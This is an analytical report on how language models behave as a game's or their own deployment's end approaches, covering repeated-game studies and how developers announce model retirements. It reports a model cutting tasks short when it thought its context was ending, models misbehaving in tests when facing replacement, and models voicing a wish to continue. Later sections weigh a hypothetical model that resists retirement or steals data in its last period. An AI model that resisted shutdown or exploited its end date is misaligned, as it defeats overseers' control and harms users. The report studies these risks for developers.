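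Gymnasium, a widely used software library for reinforcement learning, now reports separately whether a task ended or a time limit cut it off. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, analysed language-model agents playing games with endless rounds and discounted payoffs. Agents that respond only to their partner's predicted next move tend toward the equilibrium of a single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, agents need to compare plans for the rounds ahead, so a long or uncertain future supports cooperation only among agents that take it into account. Simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, supported the theoretical results.

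### Running out of context

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent that spends hours on a programming task can fill its context window before finishing the task.

In 2025 Cognition rebuilt its programming agent, Devin, to run on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported that the model managed its own context window. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) says that the model summarised its work aggressively near the end of the window and saved notes to files. *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael) adds that it took shortcuts and finished tasks too early when it seemed to be running out of room. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens were left, and its wrong estimates were precise. In response, Cognition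 switched on a test version with a one-million-token window but let the model use only 200,000 tokens, so that it seemed to have plenty of room left.

This is the nearest thing to a last-period effect in an AI system at work, though it isn't defection, because the model gained nothing at a partner's expense. Wrapping up early can be sensible, since a summary is more useful than an unfinished program. It is a mistake when the end is further away than the model estimates. The students in Duffy and colleagues' game who guessed which round would be the last made a similar mistake.

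The remedy made the limit seem further away without changing it. Cognition didn't compare a known limit with an unknown one, so the episode can't show which kind of end is better. Cognition also made these observations while testing a product, not in a controlled experiment.

### Games that end by chance

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending. The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and older models from both companies played when the chance was 10% or 25%. Their opponents included tit for tat, grim trigger and eight other preset strategies.

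Each tournament began with 24 players and ran for five phases of 276 matches each. After each phase, the number of copies of each strategy rose or fell according to its success. For every move, a model received the rules, the chance of termination, the match history and an instruction to maximise its total score. Across seven tournaments, the models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each.

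Hazards of 10% and 25% correspond to δ of 0.9 and 0.75, which are high enough to support cooperation with these payoffs. A hazard of 75% gives a δ of 0.25, which is far too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. At that hazard, Gemini switched to almost constant defection, as the theory predicts, but OpenAI's model cooperated almost constantly.

Match length may explain part of this contrast. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, compared with a tenth when the chance is 10%. A model that always opens by cooperating, and retaliates later against defectors, will cooperate more often in very short matches even if it ignores the chance of ending. That could explain why OpenAI's model cooperated more. Gemini must have changed its opening move, because it could not have defected almost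 constantly in such short matches without opening with defection.

The models often mentioned the risk of the game ending when explaining their moves, but sometimes drew odd conclusions from it. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected partly because it reasoned that the game might end soon and short-term points should therefore come first. Yet that risk is low enough to make cooperation worthwhile with a partner who reciprocates. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that such reasoning helps determine the models' moves, but even if it does, a model that considers the horizon can still misjudge what it implies.

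Each combination of models and hazard ran only once, and none of the tournaments had a fixed end. The tournaments show that models can respond to how likely an end is, but not whether models behave better when the end date is unknown.

### Dal Bó's comparison with models as the players

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Dal Bó's comparison of games ended by a die roll with games of a fixed number of rounds, using six language models as players. Each session had 24 players, four copies of each model. In the prompt, they told each model that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, and would earn a dollar for every 200 points. They labelled the moves U and D or L and R, and did not mention cooperation or defection.

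The table shows the overall rates of cooperation. Each row compares games of the same expected length.

| Expected rounds | Humans, die | Humans, fixed | Models, die | Models, fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.3% | 33.3% | 16.2% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 10.1% | 38.4% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 21.4% | 37.8% | 24.0% |

The models' results in the last row closely resemble those of people, but the first row suggests a different explanation for the models' gap. A game with δ = 0 lasts exactly one round, as does a fixed one-round game, and people treated the two alike. The models cooperated 17 points more in the version with the die. In the four-round comparison, their gap was only 14 points, so the wording of the prompt could account for all of that gap. Zheng and colleagues also suspect this, and suggest that models may be overly influenced by wording about the future.

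The averages also hide large differences between models.

| Model | Fixed, 1 round | Die, δ = 0 | Fixed, 4 rounds | Die, δ = ¾ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 100% | 30.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0% | 62.5% | 40.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 21.1% | 13.5% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

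In the longer game, only the two Claude models cooperated much more when a die decided the end than when the end was fixed. The other four averaged 14% cooperation with the die and 18% with the fixed end. o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, defected almost every time under both endings. This matches the theory for a fixed end, but with the die at δ = ¾, cooperation was also an equilibrium and would have earned them more.

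The percentages for one-round games appear to come from only 32 choices per model, made by copies of the same model that are likely to behave alike. The comparison with humans is also inexact, because Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs and Zheng and colleagues used one.

### Other comparisons of known and open-ended games

Teo (2026) made a similar comparison with a shared fund in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Four copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round, and every token put into the fund returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Teo told some groups that the game would last a known number of rounds and others that it would continue with a stated probability. The models were all from the Qwen 2.5 family and ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

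The largest model, when trained to follow instructions, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. The smaller models, and versions without that training, showed no such difference. Even when the prompt identified the current round as the last, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings. Teo treats the exception as noise.

Among people, most of the difference between fixed and random ends comes from the last few rounds. Teo's model, Qwen 2.5, contributed less throughout the fixed game, but its contributions didn't drop in the final round. Teo attributes this to the model associating games without a fixed end with cooperation, and not working backward from the last round. If so, an uncertain end raised the model's average cooperation but didn't deter it from exploiting the last round, because it didn't do that even when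 the end was fixed. However, Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and newer models behave differently in a known last round.

Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, also compared games of known and unknown length. They had pairs of models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma as two suspects under arrest, in five languages. Half of the versions included the total number of rounds in the prompt, and the others included only the number of the current round. The prompt also described each player as cooperative or selfish. They ran each version ten times.

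Penalties were generally lower when the players didn't know the number of rounds, which suggests more cooperation. But Proverbio and colleagues report penalties instead of cooperation rates, and different conduct can produce the same penalty. In their game, each player loses 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the cooperator loses 10 and the defector nothing. An average loss of 5 points per round could mean that one player exploited the other in every round, so that half of all moves were cooperative. It could also mean that both cooperated in a quarter of the rounds and both defected in the rest, so that only a quarter of moves were cooperative. It is also unclear which models were tested, because the description of the method lists Gemini 1.5 where the results have Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

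Players' histories also complicate comparisons, because once two groups start to behave differently, each has a different past to respond to. *Coopshift* (2026) avoids this by giving models the same scripted record of earlier play and asking for a single decision. In one condition, it tells them that the game ends after this round. In the other, it tells them that another round has a 99% chance of happening, that moves will be visible in future rounds, and that the goal is to maximise long-run points.

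Across seven games, telling models to expect more rounds raised or lowered cooperation depending on the game and how far the model's training had progressed. On average, it made models more cooperative in sharing a common resource but hardly changed how much they gave to a shared fund. Even the increase in sharing can't be attributed to the horizon alone, because the two instructions differ in three ways.

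### When models know the last round

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The prompt always gave the total number of rounds. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated in the games that measured cooperation, such as prisoner's dilemmas and shared funds.

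| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99–100% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, the known last round. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero in round 10. The models' written reasons changed at the same point, from trust and reputation to strategy and defection. This is the clearest last-period effect in any of these experiments, and it is sharper than the effect among people, who typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in a known last round.

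Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, though he can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction to such games. The drop from almost 100% to 57% may not be a last-period effect. The Claude models in the table played only against preset strategies, some of which always defect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in round 9, those response rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in round 10.

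This behaviour can also change between versions of a model. Overall cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% to 57% over four generations of Google's Flash models. A company that chose a model because it cooperated to the end might lose that behaviour with the next update.

When models can cooperate by degrees, the change may come more gradually. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents repeatedly chose quantities, and a larger quantity from one reduced the other's profit. Their combined profit was highest when each chose 3.75. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25 in the final round, which maximized its own profit given its partner's choice. The paper concludes that concern for the partner fades steadily as the end approaches, but two moves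 by one agent are weak evidence for that.

### Limits that the models never saw

A game can have a fixed length that only the experimenter knows. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier claim that players knew the upper limit of a prisoner's dilemma lasting between 7 and 15 rounds. If players know the limit, backward induction predicts defection in every round. The models cooperated in 89% to 95% of valid moves, and kept cooperating through round 15, which had appeared to be a striking departure from theory.

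Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked the records and found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds, but the prompt had given only the number of the current round. The models therefore could not reason back from a known last round. Their cooperation was compatible with the theory, but it does not show how they would have behaved if they had known when the game would end.

The audit also found that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and that the software had replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. A model that reached the limit could therefore appear to have a consistent strategy. The figures of 89% to 95% exclude those moves.

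Experimenters still hide the length of a game from its players. Players in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) faced 30 rounds but knew only that the game had a good chance of continuing. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents decided in each period whether to attack, for at most ten periods, but were told in the prompt that the number of periods was unknown. Both designs test behaviour under an uncertain end. In the second, the agents can also end the game themselves, because any attack stops it.

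### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline, and the other nine did not.

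GPT-5.2 changed the most. Excluding games against itself, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, a level of nuclear posturing, to 900, above the threshold for threatening a strategic strike. Claude Sonnet 4 had a median of about 850 with or without a deadline, but its share of wins fell from 100% without one to 33% with one. Gemini 3 Flash won a quarter of its games without a deadline and three of eight with one.

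In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack on the final turn, which a random accident built into the simulation turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced. Like a late bid on eBay, the attack left the other side no time to respond. But half of the games with deadlines ended more than two turns early, so attacks at the deadline were only part of the pattern.

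Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios and not varied separately. A scenario about a regime fighting for survival may lead models to make more extreme choices than one about an alliance, whatever the time limit. GPT-5.2's mix of opponents also differed. Three of its four games without a deadline were against Claude, the strongest player in such games, compared with three of its eight games with a deadline. Even so, against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one.

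The deadline in these games ends the relationship and also determines the winner, so the side that is behind has little to lose by escalating just before it. A player who is 5 points behind in a prisoner's dilemma has no such reason to gamble, because she keeps the points she has. The simulations are good evidence that a deadline can change a model's conduct sharply, but the change may come from the prospect of certain defeat rather than from the end of the relationship.

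### Role-play, imitation and stakes

In all of these games, the model plays a part, whether as a student, a suspect or a head of state. It may do what such a character would do in a story, which may differ from what it would do as an agent with a real task. Small changes to the part can greatly change the model's behavior. In a bluffing game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited, rewording the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 66%, but left Claude Haiku's near 59%.

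The models have probably also learned from published accounts of the experiments they are repeating. Zheng and colleagues' prompt follows Dal Bó's instructions down to the exchange rate, so a model could reproduce his results from memory. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that varying the hazard makes memorised answers less useful. Varying it does make copying the winner of an old tournament harder, but Gemini could have learned its response at a hazard of 75% from any game theory textbook, since the idea that a short future favours defection is standard material.

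The models also have nothing obvious at stake. Unlike Dal Bó's students, who took their earnings home, they can't spend the dollars a prompt promises them. Training may still have given some models a tendency to pursue high scores, which might make them act much like a player with a stake. Researchers can't distinguish this from imitation by looking at the moves alone.

People's behaviour before a fixed end changes with practice, but a language model normally retains nothing from earlier matches unless the prompt includes it. *SODE* (2026) tests for a similar change in models by giving its agents counts of cooperation and defection in earlier episodes and tracking whether the first defection comes sooner as the episodes go on.

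These limits matter more for explaining why an agent acts as it does than for predicting what it will do at work. An AI purchasing agent that cheats a supplier on the last order of a contract causes the same loss whether it calculated the gain or copied the move from a textbook. For prediction, the main weakness is that the evidence is old and varied. Developers have since released stronger models, and Affonso's results give little reason to expect them to behave like their predecessors.

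The lack of a stake matters more for the withdrawal of a model. A player can gain points by defecting in round 10 even if it cares only about the game, but a model about to be withdrawn has nothing comparable to gain unless it has goals beyond its current task. None of these experiments tested for such goals or told a model that it would soon be withdrawn.

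## Announcing the retirement or shutdown of AI systems

Deprecation is a developer's announcement that it will withdraw an AI model, and retirement is the withdrawal itself. Developers retire models often, and most tell customers the date beforehand, so a retirement usually resembles the end of a job with a notice period.

### How much notice developers give

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. It may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Google announces each model's retirement date in a changelog, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the entries for November and December 2026.

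| Model | Announced | Ends | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 and o3 (OpenAI) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
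| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | none |

OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with only half the notice it now promises for generally available models, and a developer complained about this on OpenAI's community forum. Anthropic's notice periods have shrunk from about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025 to about two months for every retirement it has scheduled since December 2025.

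When Google retires one of the models in the table, it sends customers' requests to a newer one. Their software may keep working, but the answers and the price can change. Google had offered Gemini 3.7 Flash at an introductory price until the end of December, then replaced it after eight weeks.

A model can also have several end dates. According to the petition *Stop Killing Claude*, Anthropic gave only days of notice before removing Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the Claude app on 15 May 2026. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that it would drop the model from Copilot, its programming assistant, on 1 September. Only after both removals did Anthropic announce the model's final date on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

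Companies also change published retirement dates. A customer asking for advice in *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro* understood that Gemini 2.5 Pro would be retired on 17 June 2026. In September, Google said it would keep serving the model until further notice, and six weeks later it announced that the model would be retired in December. Google also postponed the retirement of an image model from October 2026 to March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

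Sometimes someone other than the developer decides to shut down an AI system. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline, as Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) reported. Anthropic now lists both as active.

### What happens to retired models

Caswell (2026) writes in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retirement almost never means complete deletion. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant use inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so keeping them lets Anthropic run a retired model again if it chooses.

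Anthropic also committed to interviewing each model about its development and use, and to recording any preferences it expresses about future models. Anthropic does not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its own retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and a support page.

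In February 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that Opus 3, which it had retired in January, would remain available to paying users of the Claude app and to developers on request. The model had expressed interest during its interview in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays. Anthropic has made no such commitment for its other models.

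### Three conditions for a last-period effect

Announcing a retirement could cause a last-period effect only if the system learns the date, it has aims beyond its current task, and some of its good conduct has depended on the prospect of future use.

A model can't normally know its own retirement date from training, because developers set the date later, but many systems can easily learn it afterward. A model that can search the web may find the announcement, and software can read a model's shutdown date from a data field that OpenAI provides. OpenAI also suggests that customers ask its programming agent, Codex, to move their projects to the replacement model, and Codex may itself be running on the outgoing model when it does this.

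A system could also guess its retirement date from how old earlier models were when they retired. Counting from the date in each model's name, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 after 12 months, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 after 13, and Sonnet 4.5 after 14. Opus 4.5 will be almost 15 months old when it retires. Of Anthropic's models with a 2025 date, only Haiku 4.5 has no scheduled retirement. A model that knew this history, its own version and today's date could probably predict its retirement date to within a few months.

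It is harder to tell whether models have aims beyond the present task. Anthropic reports that some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anima Labs, a research group that opposes the way developers retire models, has collected 630 interviews with 14 Claude models and says all current ones prefer to continue. However, Anthropic warns that answers in its own retirement interviews may depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. A model might also express fear of its end because such fear is common in the human writing it learned from.

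A wish to stay in service isn't enough to produce a last-period effect in an AI system. A system with only that wish would act like an employee who fights her dismissal. To act like an employee who steals in her last week, exploiting an end she can't change, it would need some other aim that misconduct could serve, such as obtaining confidential data for a cause it favoured.

The third condition has the least supporting evidence. A model's good conduct seems to come mostly from training, and customers don't pay the model for behaving well. Good conduct also doesn't appear to delay a model's retirement much, since Anthropic retires most models at about the same age and says it does so to make room for new ones.

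Opus 3 is a partial exception, because Anthropic kept it available partly for its character and popularity. If later models learned that popular models last longer, they would have a reason to try to be liked, which can conflict with behaving well. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a critic who saw the users' campaign to save GPT-4o as part of the problem. He thought the model had become so good at catering to people that they resisted its retirement.

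A developer could test the third condition by giving copies of a model the same ordinary work and telling some that they will retire tomorrow and others that they will retire in a year. Customer complaints during a real notice period would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic has warned that deprecated models are likely to be less reliable, and reliability could drop without any change in the model's aims.

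### A fixed public date

If a system fails any of the three conditions, hiding its end date can't improve its conduct. The rest of this comparison therefore assumes a system that meets all three, at least to some degree.

Some models have a fixed retirement date for most of their lives. In January 2026, Google Cloud released a tool for trying on clothes virtually, and by May it had listed the tool's retirement for exactly one year after the release. If models resemble people, who seldom behave badly until a known end is near, the period in which the system might act on the date would be much shorter than a year. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that period was at most one seventh of the model's 14-month life, because Anthropic announced the date 61 days ahead.

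A fixed date is easiest for users because they can test a replacement before they need it, but they may still lose something the replacement doesn't offer. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* describes a family wellness app that had to keep its data processing in Canada, when the recommended replacements appeared to run only elsewhere. The notice at least gave the app's developer time to look for another solution.

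Users can also shorten the exposed period. If a bank moves its most sensitive work to the new model in the first week of a 60-day notice period, that work is exposed for only a week. Google Cloud helps a little by blocking new access to a model a month before it retires.

Announcing a fixed end date is the policy least likely to damage trust, because the developer conceals nothing. But if the developer keeps moving its dates, users and models learn to discount them, and a fixed date then becomes an uncertain one.

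### A window

Anthropic gives most of its active models an earliest retirement date but no latest one. For example, it says it will retire Claude Opus 5.5 no sooner than 22 September 2027. A model's risk of retirement is therefore close to zero for the first year and high soon afterwards. A system that knew how long earlier models had lasted would learn little more from an exact date.

A developer could make retirement much less predictable by choosing the date at random. If each model had a one-in-14 chance of being retired every month, models would last 14 months on average. But a fifth would be retired within three months, and about an eighth would still be running after 28. Customers would hesitate to build anything on a model that might be retired so soon, and the developer would have to keep paying to run the old ones.

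Even then, customers would want notice once the draw had selected a model for retirement, and the notice would reveal the date. Uncertainty could still support good conduct until the notice was given, as in the model of notice described earlier, but not during the final 60 days.

A narrower window, such as "some time in November", disrupts users less. They must be ready by 1 November, so they lose at most a month of use. The system's last day is no longer certain, but a system planning one profitable misdeed might still act by 1 November, like the bidders in auctions with a random close. The window would then only bring the misdeed forward.

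A developer can announce a window for a model's retirement instead of an exact date without deceiving the model. A developer that sincerely says "some time in November" has told the model as much as it has told everyone else.

### No notice

A company can retire a model on the day it announces the retirement, as Google did when it replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash. The model then has no notice period to exploit, but users can't test the replacement or finish long projects on the old model. Sending their requests to a newer model prevents an immediate failure but doesn't solve those problems. Ordinary users already get less notice than businesses. AI CERTs reports that OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT and did so on 13 February, whereas developers had three months' warning for the version they used.

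A policy of no notice also affects models long before they retire, because each could be retired on any day. Gemini 4 Argon will have lasted only nine weeks. If such short lifetimes became common, the prospect of future use would matter little from the start. A high risk that a relationship will end at any moment can worsen conduct throughout it.

If a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer should withdraw it at once, without notice, just as an employer cuts off access for an employee suspected of copying secrets. OpenAI's safety exception allows this while preserving notice for other models. A developer that keeps the weights can still run the model privately afterwards for a retirement interview.

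Retiring a model without notice does not have to damage trust, provided the developer has said openly that it may do so. It would be different if the developer had already chosen the date but assured the model that no retirement was planned.

### Telling users but not the model

Current practice in ordinary conversations is already close to this policy. Developers announce the retirement date in emails to customers and on their websites, and the model sees it only if a user mentions it or the model looks it up. A copy of the model that is given a retirement interview learns the date, but copies in other conversations don't automatically learn it.

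If the developer tells users the retirement date but withholds it from the model, users get the full benefit of notice and the model has no final period in which the date could affect its conduct. But the date would be hard to keep from the model. The developer would have to remove it from search results, software documentation and users' own messages, and prevent the model from inferring it from earlier retirements. A chatbot without web access might never encounter the date, but an agent that spends days working on a customer's computer systems could easily come across a migration plan. Such agents could also do the most damage.

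Leaving a model's retirement date out of the prompt is different from lying about it. An employer needn't begin every meeting by reminding an employee when she retires. But if she asks and he gives her a false date, she has good reason to doubt his other promises. If an AI developer lied to a model in this way, people would probably write about it, and later models might learn of it in training. Those models could no longer assume that they were staying in service just because they hadn't been given a retirement notice.

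Models may also notice less blatant attempts to manage their attitudes. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably addressed welfare concerns in Claude Opus 4.7 with shallow methods that did not fool the model.

### Making the end matter less

Developers can also reduce what a system loses when it is retired. Suppose a system values staying in service at 100 points and permanent deletion at 0, and resisting retirement has a one-in-ten chance of success. If the developer deletes retired models, resistance is worth 10 points to the system. If the developer keeps retired models available with limited access, which the system values at 80, resistance is worth only 2 points, a one-in-ten chance of gaining 20.

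The incentive reverses if the system would lose that access by resisting. Accepting retirement is then worth 80 points if the developer keeps its promise, and resisting is still worth 10. In this example, accepting is better as long as the system sees more than a one-in-eight chance that the developer will keep its promise.

Anthropic's promise to keep models' weights may reduce a model's motive to resist retirement, but it wouldn't deter a model from stealing data on its last day, because the promise isn't conditional on good conduct. A conditional promise could deter the theft if the developer were likely to discover it, but it would also reward a system for hiding its misconduct well.

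Stored weights may mean little to a system that wants people to use it. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's commitment an excellent first step but wants practical ways to keep some access to old models. A reader of the post proposed restarting them from time to time. Anthropic says it can't keep every model in service because the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

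In *On Deprecations*, Tessera and Janus (2025) object to all retirement of models because it is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too soon. Anima Labs, where both work, also disputes that cost justifies retirement. It argues that customers who pay in advance for dedicated capacity could keep an old model running with little effort from Anthropic, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in high demand when Anthropic deprecated it. The group has offered to help form a foundation to look after retired models. OpenAI already says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown.

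All of this assumes that the system values its continuation, which nobody has established for any present model. If it doesn't, preserved weights give it no reason to behave differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* treats the Opus 3 newsletter as an example of a company humanising software. A system might instead care about something else, such as a political cause, and would then value limited access after retirement only if that access served the cause.

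The objection is a good reason not to spend heavily on retirement measures, but a weaker reason to delete the weights, since storing them costs little and lets researchers study old models later.

Developers can also train models to mind retirement less, and Anthropic says this is part of its approach. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that newer Claude models object to deprecation much less than older ones did. She suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company, in ways that harm them. The change would be welcome if the models really mind less, but if they have only learned to write calmly about retirement, they still have a motive to resist it and developers have lost a warning sign.

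### Openness or uncertainty

The best argument for keeping a model's end date uncertain is that copies of a model tend to behave alike. A thousand employees who retire on the same day will differ in their honesty and plans, and most will do no harm, but a thousand copies of a model might all reach the same conclusion about their last day. Hiding the date would deny them an obvious moment to act. Even a small chance that they would all do harm could outweigh the inconvenience of a less precise date, especially if they run important systems.

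But hiding the date might only change when the copies act. Copies that reason alike could all choose the first day on which retirement was possible. A system planning a single harmful act might also act immediately if it feared being shut down tomorrow, like the insecure ruler who seized the mill. If it knew the date, it could wait, which would give its developer more time to discover the plan.

For now, the case for announcing retirement dates is stronger than the case for hiding them. Users need the date, and capable systems can often find or estimate it. Developers can reduce the danger of a model knowing its end date by limiting what it may do in its last period. If they tried to hide the date and failed, their promises could become less credible. Anthropic doesn't discuss hiding retirement dates from its models, but it says it wants "high-trust relationships" with them, and deceiving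 them about their retirement would be hard to reconcile with that.

Developers should answer truthfully if a model asks about its end date, but they don't have to announce the date at the start of every conversation. They should also move the most sensitive work to the model's replacement early. The argument for keeping the date uncertain would become much stronger if tests showed that models doing ordinary work behaved worse once they learned it, and that withholding it prevented the decline.
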